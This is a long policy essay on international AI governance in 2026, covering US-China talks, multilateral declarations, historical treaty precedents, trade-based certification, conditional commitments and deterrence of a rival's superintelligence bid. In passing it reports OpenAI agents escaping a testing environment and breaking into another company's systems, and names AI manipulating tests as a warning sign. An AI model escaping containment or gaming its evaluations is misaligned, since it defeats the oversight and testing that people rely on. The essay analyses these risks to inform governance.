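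None of these requests is binding. The first is oddly addressed to companies, which can promise to test their models, when only governments can make testing mandatory. The signatories could require testing for any model sold in their countries, and the European Commission already enforces duties of this kind. The Netherlands, which signed, is home to ASML, which makes the machines used to produce advanced chips. Together these governments could put pressure on developers in countries that did not sign, but the Call does not commit them to do so.

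### The Paris Call

France had not signed the Call for Control, but seven weeks later it helped produce a declaration that builds on that call. The French president's office published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on November 9. The declaration commits "policy makers, researchers and developers" to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared technical standards and testing methods would support the framework and keep up with new capabilities. The declaration also calls for "tangible and immediate results" in several areas, including incident reporting and verification.

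The Paris Call is more practical than the Call for Control because developers have also committed to it, and evaluators need their cooperation to test a model properly. If the framework produces tests that several countries accept, a company could no longer choose the country with the easiest tests. But the Paris Call is a political declaration, so no court can enforce it, and shared tests do not determine what should happen to a model that fails.

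### China's new organization

In July 2026, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that China presented it to developing countries as a way to share AI rather than let a few American companies dominate it. Pakistan, a founding member, told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

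Sharing AI is a different aim from limiting it, and may give more countries the means to build capable models. An organization that distributes access could require members to accept safety rules in return, as in the nuclear bargain. But China would have to want this, and so far it has used the organization mainly to attract countries that fear being shut out. The organization also has no authority over American developers.

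### The United Nations and the G20

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a forum for governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The forum first met in Geneva in July 2026. That month the panel published a preliminary report, which found that AI's capabilities were advancing faster than the understanding needed to govern them (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026).

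The panel's scientists can assess evidence, but they cannot demand to see a company's unreleased model. Their main contribution may be a risk assessment that rival governments both accept. Washington is unlikely to trust Beijing's assessment of an American model, or vice versa, but both might accept one from a panel with members from many countries.

The Security Council's session on September 23 attracted more attention. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the members and asked for international cooperation. Roytburg and Aguirre both describe speeches and proposals but no decision. The Council could be the most powerful of these bodies because it can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

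Britain hopes to do better through the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in September that he wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. But the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and the group works by consensus. It also cannot make law, so any agreement would depend on each government carrying it out at home. Burnham may still have opportunities that the Call for Control lacks, because the American and Chinese leaders normally attend G20 summits.

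### The Red Lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026, but they had not done so by early December. None of the declarations from September or November prohibits any kind of AI system or opens treaty negotiations, which the campaign's organizers would have accepted as a first step. The closest step is the request to "explore" a new institution.

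Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called in September for international red lines and independent verification. He said AI that escapes its testing environment is "too powerful". By that standard, OpenAI had already crossed a red line in July, when its AI escaped a testing environment.

The EU has legally prohibited some uses of AI since February 2025, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images, but a company could obey all of these prohibitions while building superintelligence.

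### The record in December 2026

| Step | Who took part | What they promised | Does it bind? | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | United States and China | To exchange views and set up a channel | No stated duty to report | Each sees only what the other sends |
| Shenzhen guardrails, November 2026 | United States and China | Unpublished | No text | No |
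| Human involvement in military AI, November 2026 | United States and China, by Bessent's account | To involve people in military decisions that use AI | No text | No |
| Call for Control, September 2026 | At first 20 countries and the European Commission | Support for testing, incident sharing and a possible institution | No | Not unless UN members create the institution |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Policymakers, researchers and developers | A common framework for evaluation | No | Evaluators might, once it exists |
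| World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 countries, led by China | To share AI | No known limits on development | No known inspections |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | UN members and independent scientists | Assessments and discussion | No | The panel reviews evidence but cannot inspect |
| Security Council session, September 2026 | Council members and company heads | No reported decision | No | No |
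| Red Lines agreement, due by the end of 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | No | No |

These documents repeatedly call for human control of AI. The Call for Control says AI should remain under "human direction, oversight and control", and Xi said much the same in both Washington and Shenzhen. Governments can easily agree on this because there is no test for what counts as human control. A laboratory in which AI systems do nearly all the research could claim to be under human control because a manager reads a weekly summary. To turn the phrase into a limit, governments would have to specify which decisions a person must make and what records would prove that a person made them.

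### Which steps could become limits

The third request in the Call for Control comes closest to describing a verified limit, because it combines capability thresholds with an institution that could check them. It is also the furthest from happening, because the countries with most of the leading developers have not signed and the signatories agreed only to explore the idea.

The framework promised in Paris is less ambitious but could produce something useful sooner. Any limit based on capabilities would need tests that more than one government trusts. Evaluators can develop those tests now, and a later agreement could add consequences for models that fail.

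The incident channel could also develop in stages into a limit on developers. The two governments might first define an incident and agree on how quickly to report it. They could then exchange technical records, so that each could check the other's explanation. Finally, they could agree to require a pause in the use of any model involved in a serious loss of control. Only that last stage would restrain a developer, but the earlier ones would give officials practice in checking each other's accounts. The channel's advantage over every multilateral declaration is that both Washington and Beijing have agreed to it.

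The AI dialogue, the UN panel and the Geneva meetings exchange information, and nothing in their present design would lead to inspections. They may still persuade governments that the danger is serious. Until one of the two governments publishes the Shenzhen guardrails, nobody can judge whether they could become limits.

### How analysts read the record

Those who see progress point to the talks themselves. Analysts quoted by CBS News said the September summit produced no major breakthrough but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. Six months earlier, no incident channel existed. Officials who meet regularly also learn whom to call and which claims to doubt, which they would need to know in a crisis.

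Others expect competition to keep the results small. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the United States and China both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". The analysts in the article thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, but that modest steps might lead to closer diplomacy later.

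The harshest critics think the declarations distract from what governments could already do. Türk asked the Human Rights Council, "where is the action?" Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence. He welcomed the calls made at the UN in September but said they were not enough.

The critics have the better argument for now, because a developer in the United States or China could comply with everything the two governments have agreed and still build superintelligence as fast as it can. The optimists may be right about where the talks are heading, but the channel is too new for anyone to know whether either government would use it to admit something embarrassing.

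Aguirre's alternative relies on national law. He wants every country to license AI systems before companies develop or release them, hold companies and their executives liable for serious harm, halt recursive self-improvement, and bar from its market companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements. A country without a frontier developer could do little to halt recursive self-improvement, but it could bar those companies without waiting for the United States or China to act.

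## Do national rules lead to international ones?

National rules have sometimes led to international ones, but rarely quickly. Of five well-known cases since 1945 in which one country passed a strict law, only one led to a treaty that nearly every country joined and mostly kept. That treaty, which protects the ozone layer, came nine and a half years after the American law.

| Case | First step | Time until an agreement | How anyone checked compliance | Result |
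|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | US ban on most aerosol propellants, 1978 | 9½ years | National reports and air samples | Ozone layer recovering |
| Biological weapons | US renunciation, 1969 | Under 2½ years | No inspections | Large secret Soviet program |
| Recombinant DNA | Researchers' pause, 1974 | No treaty on the research | Funding bodies and local committees | Work resumed under national guidelines |
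| Nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, 1986 | 5 months | Radiation detectors abroad | Duty to warn other countries |
| Nuclear weapons | Failed global plan, 1946 | 22 years | Inspections, mainly of countries without the bomb | Nine nuclear-armed states |

### Ozone

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases found in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFC propellants in nearly all sprays in March 1978. Sprays had accounted for over half of American CFC consumption, and the ban cut CFC use in sprays by about 95%, according to the Federal Register (1993).

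Americans gave up very little. An estimate published by the CPSC (1977), the consumer safety regulator, put the industry's losses at up to $267 million a year for four years. But it also put consumers' savings at up to $240 million a year, because sprays without CFCs typically sold for 8 to 19 cents less.

At first the national rules made a treaty harder to negotiate. In the early 1980s, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFCs in sprays, as most of them already had, while the European Community wanted everyone to cap production capacity, as it already had. Each side wanted the other to make the sacrifices, and the framework treaty they signed in Vienna in March 1985 contained no limits.

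In May 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American chemical companies feared that a lawsuit would lead to stricter rules at home, and in 1986 their trade association endorsed international limits, which would bind foreign competitors too. In September 1987, the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, promising to cut certain CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 (EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993)).

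The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out. *Article 4* of the original UNEP text required members to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the Protocol taking effect. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, later, money to help them do it.

Scientists can also catch cheating by sampling the air. In 2018, researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreal Protocol*, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

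### Biological weapons and genetic engineering

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, so this too was a fairly small sacrifice. Britain had already proposed a treaty. Once the Soviet Union stopped insisting that the treaty also cover chemical weapons, countries agreed quickly, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972.

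The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, which made it easier to negotiate but also easy to violate. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards created Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization that hid a huge weapons program. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

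People who worked in the Soviet biological weapons program later said that many of their colleagues never believed the Americans had stopped their own. The United States really had renounced these weapons, but the Soviet Union had no way to check this to its own satisfaction. If Washington halted a dangerous line of AI research, Beijing might also doubt that the work had stopped.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections after it took effect. Negotiations began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Governments that sign an easy AI agreement now and leave verification for later may likewise never agree on it.

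Biologists restrained themselves without a treaty. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked colleagues worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. Britain wrote its own, and other countries drew on both sets.

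The American guidelines were binding only on laboratories with federal funding, though companies mostly followed them. The accidents people had feared from the early experiments didn't happen, and officials gradually relaxed the rules. This is an example of national standards spreading without a treaty. But the researchers were giving up only some time and perhaps a prize, and none of them expected a rival laboratory to dominate the world. The pause also had no effect on scientists working in secret, such as those at Biopreparat, which was starting to apply the same techniques to germs at about this time.

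### Nuclear accidents and nuclear weapons

The Soviet government did not publicly announce the Chernobyl reactor explosion of April 26, 1986, for two days, by which time a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. On September 26, governments adopted two conventions through the IAEA. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could send radiation across a border, and the other covers emergency help.

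Governments could move so fast because the IAEA had already published non-binding guidelines on both subjects, and after Chernobyl they had the political will to agree on binding rules. This supports the advice of Scher and colleagues to have a text ready before leaders want one. However, neither convention made reactors safer. A convention on reactor safety took until 1994, and it relies on countries reviewing each other's reports. After an AI disaster, governments might agree within months to warn each other but still take years to agree on how to prevent the next one.

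With nuclear weapons, the global proposal came first. In June 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, Bernard Baruch proposed to the UN that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, violators could not use a veto to escape punishment, and the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not surrender its veto. The plan had failed by the end of the year, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

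In August 1946, while the talks continued, Congress passed a law that severely restricted the sharing of nuclear information, even with Britain. The law strengthened American control of the technology but did nothing to make an international authority more likely.

When the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, five countries had tested nuclear weapons. The treaty let them keep those weapons and stopped most other countries from getting any. President Kennedy had feared there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But inspectors missed a secret Iraqi program until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

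The United States and the Soviet Union found it easier to agree on limits to other countries' nuclear weapons than to their own. This suggests that the United States and China might agree to keep superintelligence away from everyone else well before they stopped racing each other to build it.

### How long treaties take

Drafting is often the quickest part of making a treaty. Experts wrote the two nuclear accident conventions in about four weeks, and formal talks on the Montreal Protocol lasted nine months. Most of the delay comes before drafting, while governments decide whether they want a deal, or afterward, while they ratify it.

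| Agreement | From signature or adoption to taking effect |
|---|---|
| Nuclear accident notification | 1 month |
| US–Soviet limits on missile defenses, 1972 | 4 months |
| Montreal Protocol | 15 months |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Almost 3 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Over 4 years |

The agreement on missile defenses is probably the closest comparison for a deal between the United States and China, because it directly limited two rivals. Those talks took 30 months, and the treaty took effect about four months after it was signed. If American and Chinese negotiators started in January 2027 and kept the same pace, their limits would take effect around November 2029. A frightening accident like Chernobyl could speed this up, and a simpler agreement would take less time. But anyone who expects superintelligence before 2030 shouldn't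 count on a treaty of this kind.

### What helped, and whether AI has it

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to clear scientific agreement, alternative technologies, and economic terms that poorer countries could accept. But the scientific agreement was incomplete when governments signed the Protocol, because researchers had not yet firmly established that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The lack of consensus about superintelligence is therefore not a decisive obstacle to an international agreement.

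The lack of a cheap substitute for superintelligence is a more serious problem. The alternative to CFC sprays cost less and did the same job. Narrower AI systems could provide some of the benefits people hope for from superintelligence, such as new medicines, but a government that wants a decisive military advantage can't get it from them.

AI has few producers for now, much as a few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. But the number of AI producers will grow as algorithms improve.

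AI has had alarming incidents but no visible disaster like Chernobyl. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, and within three months the United States and China had agreed to set up an incident channel. Governments do seem to respond to frightening events, but their response has been in proportion to how frightening the events were.

Trade penalties are only partly in place. The United States can withhold chips, and large markets can refuse products. But China planned to make its own AI chips before the American restrictions (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and a penalty weakens as its target becomes less dependent on the withheld product.

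AI also lacks the physical evidence drifting across borders that helped with both ozone and Chernobyl. Nobody can detect a secret training run by sampling the air. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 paper on failures of coordination, adds that whoever cheats in secret may gain a large first-mover advantage. A CFC manufacturer that cheated could gain only some extra sales. The paper also suggests that if leaders see falling behind as certain and immediate but an AI catastrophe as only possible and distant, they may race even when they believe the danger is real.

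### Why five cases do not make a rule

Five cases are too few to show that national rules must come first or that treaties without inspections always fail. Even if only four conditions mattered (a cheap substitute, few producers, a visible disaster and trade penalties), they could be present or absent in 16 combinations, most of which would have no example here.

These cases are also a biased sample because they are famous. Few people write histories of the many national safety laws that other countries ignored. Different examples could support a different lesson, and AI researchers do choose different ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) surveys proposals modeled on civil aviation, climate science, particle physics and financial regulation as well as nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for each article of their proposed treaty, but they accept that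 earlier agreements show only that similar mechanisms are feasible, not that they would work for AI.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a review of many treaties as evidence that agreements are most likely to achieve their aims when enforcement is tied to trade and finance laws. The ozone case fits this finding. The finding may not apply to a contest in which governments think their survival is at stake, because few of the treaties available to study dealt with anything like that.

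### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose turning national rules into global ones through trade. Countries would set up an International AI Organization to certify governments rather than companies. It would check whether a country had adopted the agreed minimum standards and whether its regulator could enforce them. The regulator would deal with companies directly, so foreign inspectors would not see the companies' secrets.

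Take two invented countries, Avaria and Borland, which both have AI companies:

1. Avaria passes a law requiring licenses for large training runs, for the companies that carry them out, and for data centers with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The organization examines the law and the regulator, and certifies Avaria.
2. Borland has no such law, so it remains uncertified.
3. Avaria stops importing products that rely on Borland's AI, and stops exporting AI chips to Borland.
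4. Borland's exporters lose customers and press their government to regulate. If Borland is too small to build its own regulator, the organization can monitor its companies on its behalf.
5. To be certified, Borland must restrict trade with uncertified countries too, which increases the pressure on the next holdout.

The last step is the cleverest because it makes punishment the default. Countries usually have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave that to another country. Under this step, every member's trade law already includes the punishment, and members would have to act together to avoid imposing it.

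To see how membership could spread, suppose Borland earns $10 billion a year from exports that involve AI, and meeting the standards would cost it $3 billion. Borland gains by joining once certified countries buy more than 30% of those exports. If Avaria buys 20%, Borland stays out. If another country that buys 15% joins Avaria, the share rises to 35% and Borland has a reason to follow. The process also works in reverse, and Trager and colleagues warn that if a few important markets left, others might leave too.

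International bodies already audit how well countries regulate airlines and shipping, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) puts countries with weak controls on money laundering on a "grey" or "black" list. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) Is a Model* reports criticism that the FATF produces too many requirements and reacts slowly to new kinds of crime. Slowness would be a bigger problem for AI standards, which can go out of date within a year.

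Certification would probably fail between the United States and China. It covers only civilian AI, so either government could move its most dangerous project into the military. It also depends on the threat of cutting off trade, and the two countries have already cut off some of that trade. The US Defense Department and other agencies ban Chinese models from their systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back*. In August 2025, Washington let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of some AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026). After that deal, Washington will find it hard to convince Beijing that only better safety rules can restore access.

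The value of superintelligence is a bigger problem, because a government that expected superintelligence to be worth far more than Borland's $10 billion would stay uncertified even if it lost every foreign customer.

Rivals may also distrust each other's regulators. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to elevator inspections, which would be less credible if a sign said the owner had done them. Trager and colleagues quote him to explain why some countries might want the international organization they propose to monitor their companies directly. But his comparison is also an objection to their basic scheme, since China would be relying on an American regulator's word about American companies, and vice versa.

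Certification would not end the main race, but it could still work well among countries that trade heavily and aren't racing each other. It could stop developers from moving to places with weak rules and give the signatories of this autumn's declarations a way to act on them.

### Convergence

Standards can also spread because governments copy each other. OpenAI's "reverse federalism" applies this idea within the United States, where states would pass matching laws that Congress could then adopt as a national baseline. Lehane (2026) argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that these laws should all require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. In his account, California established the disclosure rules, New York showed that another state could adopt them, and Illinois added outside verification.

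He hopes a federal law would in turn be the basis for an American-led international framework. Altman has proposed a forum that would share the technology with countries that follow its rules, giving them an incentive to join.

Copying is fast and needs no treaty, but the shared standard may be weak. In July 2026, Lehane warned states against "policy creep" beyond his core elements and said federal experts, not states, should carry out highly technical reviews. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With Reverse Federalism Strategy* describes the plan as a lobbying campaign to get rules that suit the company. By September, Lehane was saying that harmonization did not mean freezing requirements. OpenAI's position had moved toward what its critics wanted, but a company that helps choose the common elements still has a lot of influence over what is left out.

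Ideas about AI safety rules already cross borders. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to align state rules with emerging global standards such as those in the EU's AI Act (PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead* (2025)). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that safety commitments by Chinese AI companies closely resembled those that mostly Western companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. In both cases, companies promised to test for severe threats and to be more open about what their models can do.

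Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks "AI safety in parallel" is about as much as the two governments can manage for now. Each country would improve safety for its own reasons, and they would exchange warnings and testing methods. He would share a technique even with an adversary if it made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. He also thinks Americans could learn from China, which has built a system of compulsory registration and testing without dramatically slowing innovation.

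This approach would make accidents less likely in both countries, and officials who have discussed the details could better judge whether the other side was serious. But it would not slow either country down. American states can converge because none of them fears that another will use AI to destroy it, and because Congress and the federal courts have authority over them all. No comparable institutions have authority over the United States and China. Sheehan accepts that his approach may be insufficient.

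### Conditional commitments

A country can pass a stricter rule that takes effect only when its rival adopts an equivalent one. The Montreal Protocol worked a little like this. It could not take effect until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals it covered, had ratified it, so no country had to start cutting its use almost alone.

Congress could ban AI systems from conducting AI research without human supervision, starting 30 days after China enacts the same ban and independent auditors confirm that it is working. American developers would lose nothing if China refused, and if it agreed, both countries would be safer without either having to go first.

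If two countries each passed a ban that took effect only once the other's was in force, neither ban would ever start. Each ban would have to depend instead on the other country passing its law, with a common starting date. Someone would also have to decide whether the two laws were equivalent. In 2007 the European Union promised to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 20% by 2020, and by 30% if other developed countries made comparable efforts. It never decided that they had, so the 30% target did not take effect.

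But the EU's 20% target didn't depend on what other countries did, and the EU met it. An American AI law could copy this structure by requiring testing, security and incident reporting from the start, and making only the most costly limits conditional on China accepting similar ones. China then couldn't block ordinary American safety rules by refusing to agree.

A limit could also take effect only when there are signs of danger. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, wants both countries to agree in advance on warning signs that would lead them to slow or stop specified kinds of development. These signs could include a rapid increase in the AI research that AI does on its own, or more sophisticated attempts by AI to manipulate tests. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a treaty under which a network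 of national AI safety institutes could pause development if audits found unacceptable risks. Governments may find it easier to promise restraint in a future emergency than to accept it today. But they would still argue over whether the emergency had begun, and test results are often ambiguous.

Conditional commitments between the United States and China would most likely fail because of secrecy. If either country could not check the other's law, its own law would either not be triggered or be triggered wrongly. Choussat and Khoja (2026) argue in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* that auditors with comprehensive access to the main AI companies could do the checking without futuristic technology. That might be enough for known companies but would help less in finding a hidden state project.

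Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, replies that verification only has to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that it isn't worth the risk. How strong verification must be depends partly on the size of the American lead. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind needs about a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If auditors took three months to discover that China had restarted, and American developers needed another month to restart, the United States would still be ahead. If its lead were only a few weeks, China might overtake it in that time.

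Whether national rules lead to international ones also depends on what each country wants. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If that is right, they face the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, and a conditional law could work with only moderately good inspections. Otherwise, the law would also need penalties. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect China to reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal.

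Sheehan opposes this kind of bargaining, at least where China would offer more safety in exchange for chips. He thinks safety work won't succeed if a country does it as a grudging concession to another. This argument is convincing for alignment research, which needs people who want to solve the problem, but less convincing for a halt, because inspectors can check that a data center is switched off even if its owner agreed reluctantly.

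## What can be done if one country or company gets there first?

Rivals may still be able to restrain the first country or company to build superintelligence if its advantage grows slowly or their nuclear weapons still deter it. Promises to share power or benefits are much easier to get before anyone knows who will be first.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the term in 2014 for an AI system, but people now also apply it to a country or company that controls one. Pimpale observes in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that much thinking about AI policy assumes a big enough lead in AI would bring such an advantage.

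The main reason to expect it is recursive self-improvement. The United States and China may be only months apart, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a country which fully automated its AI research could leap far ahead of its rival. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows how this could happen with a toy model of economic growth. Suppose an economy's size at time t is e^(t²), so that its growth rate keeps rising, and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then larger by a factor of

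e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1).

The leader is ahead by a factor of 2.7 at the start, about 20 at t = 1 and about 150 at t = 2, although the follower is never more than one unit of time behind. With ordinary exponential growth, the factor would stay at 2.7.

Physical bottlenecks may prevent one country or company from pulling far ahead. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through a thousand small steps, and much sooner in some fields than in others. Scientists would still have to validate discoveries, and factories would have to make the products. This argument is good for weapons that have to be built, but weaker for cyberattacks, because software takes seconds to copy.

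Theft could also keep the gap between the leader and its rivals small. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that China might be able to steal American models even late in the process, but might still fail to compete because it has fewer chips.

### Nuclear weapons as a limit

A country that can absorb a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker's cities is very hard to dominate. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, describe three ways to take away that ability. An attacker could destroy all the weapons at once, disable the communications that carry launch orders, or intercept whatever survived. All three are difficult, because one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, and British submarines carry sealed letters that may tell the commander to retaliate if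 the government has been destroyed. The attacker also couldn't test its plan in advance.

Even small failure rates matter here. If an attacker had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and the attempts were independent, its chance of destroying them all would be only 5%. If its missile defenses also stopped 90% of the surviving weapons, the chance that none got through would rise to 74%. Few leaders would accept a roughly one-in-four chance of losing at least one city. The real odds might be worse, since one successful deception could hide many weapons at once.

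Pimpale (2026) makes the opposite case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that cost has protected nuclear forces. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the arms race. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the country leading in AI could afford to stop each new missile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut military costs tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would also make satellites and underwater drones that search for submarines affordable.

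Both arguments depend on how fast the weaker country can respond. If it has years, it can build decoys, move its launchers more often and make its submarines quieter. If AI advances faster than it can adapt, its forces will at times be vulnerable. It might not notice that they are, because the stronger country could find a better way to analyze existing satellite images without building anything visible.

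The leader might not exploit its advantage. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to disarm the Soviet Union. But a Lawfare article points out that the first country with human-level AI might have a reason to attack before its rivals caught up. And most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would have to rely on an ally's for deterrence.

Even without a treaty, nuclear powers can protect their own forces. However, a government that feared for its weapons might let junior officers launch them or decide more quickly whether an attack was real, and either would make an accidental war more likely.

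### Which decisions can't wait

Laws and institutions run on schedules that AI would not automatically speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the first Covid vaccine in the United States, for which a key meeting on emergency approval took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the regulator had to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology were advancing ten times faster, the same delay would cover most of a year's progress at today's pace.

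MacAskill and Moorhouse partly accept the common reply that an aligned superintelligence could solve whatever problems remain. They accept it for some problems, but not for those that arrive before the superintelligence does or for solutions that are available only before then.

| Decision | When to make it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| How countries will share power and benefits | Before | The winner will have little reason to share |
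| How to prevent a seizure of power at home | Before | The likely winners will resist limits |
| Who runs governments and AI companies | Before | Terms of office last for years |
| What AI should do when orders conflict with the law | Before | Someone may give such an order early on |
| How to govern settlement beyond the solar system | Ban it for now and decide the rest later | Delay leaves time to use AI advice |
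| Which new drugs to develop | Mostly later | AI may soon search much faster |

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments agree in advance on a signal that the acceleration has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. A law or treaty could use that signal to trigger emergency measures, so officials would not have to argue about definitions during a crisis. However, companies would have to report AI's share of the work honestly, and that share is hard to measure.

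Safety rules such as compulsory testing could also slow the most dangerous period. MacAskill and Moorhouse think these rules would probably need international agreement to work. Even people who want to start with national law therefore have a reason to negotiate early.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang believe that governments already have a way to stop a rival from getting there first, which they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. In general terms, the argument goes like this:

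1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could overpower the others. If it lost control, they would be in danger too.
2. Its rivals can't trust a promise that it will use the technology peacefully.
3. They therefore watch its projects and threaten to disable any that looks like a bid for dominance.
4. They can carry out the threat because advanced AI depends on large data centers, fragile supply chains and companies with weak security.
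5. Each state expects this, so none makes the bid, and all have a reason to accept inspections.

Threats against the project would escalate from warnings and covert disruption to open attack. This approach aims to stop the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack. It would not work once a superintelligence can protect itself and its owner.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, using the United States as the leader and China as the challenger. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that China will then act and delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one person's judgment, but they show that a plan can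 fail even if each part will probably work.

Critics object first that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Unlike a nuclear strike, the automation of AI research happens gradually, so the United States could add computing power a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) discusses a related proposal, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for airstrikes on rogue data centers, which assumes that outsiders can detect some level of progress and stop it in time.

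Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully autonomous AI research is a usable red line, and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find the exact threshold. This is a fair point about attacks, because a government knows when it is making one, but it is less convincing about research, because a laboratory could cross an unclear line while doing what it regards as ordinary work.

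A more serious objection is that a rival's progress is hard to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that spies who count chips and data centers may miss a better algorithm. For example, the efficiency of the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Spies might also mistake a new cloud-computing service for an attempt to build superintelligence.

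False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose a rival has 50 large AI projects, one of which is a real bid for dominance. If intelligence agencies have a 90% chance of recognizing the real one and a 10% chance of wrongly suspecting each of the others, they should expect 0.9 correct alarms and 4.9 false ones, so only about one alarm in six would be genuine. If each government knows that the other might act on such evidence, it may decide to strike first.

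Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. Their plan would reduce the dangers through inspections, regular talks and data centers far from cities. They are partly right about the cause, since governments spy on each other's AI projects and could attack them without MAIM. But a public doctrine could make an attack seem more acceptable, and officials would have less time to question a false alarm if they had already promised to respond.

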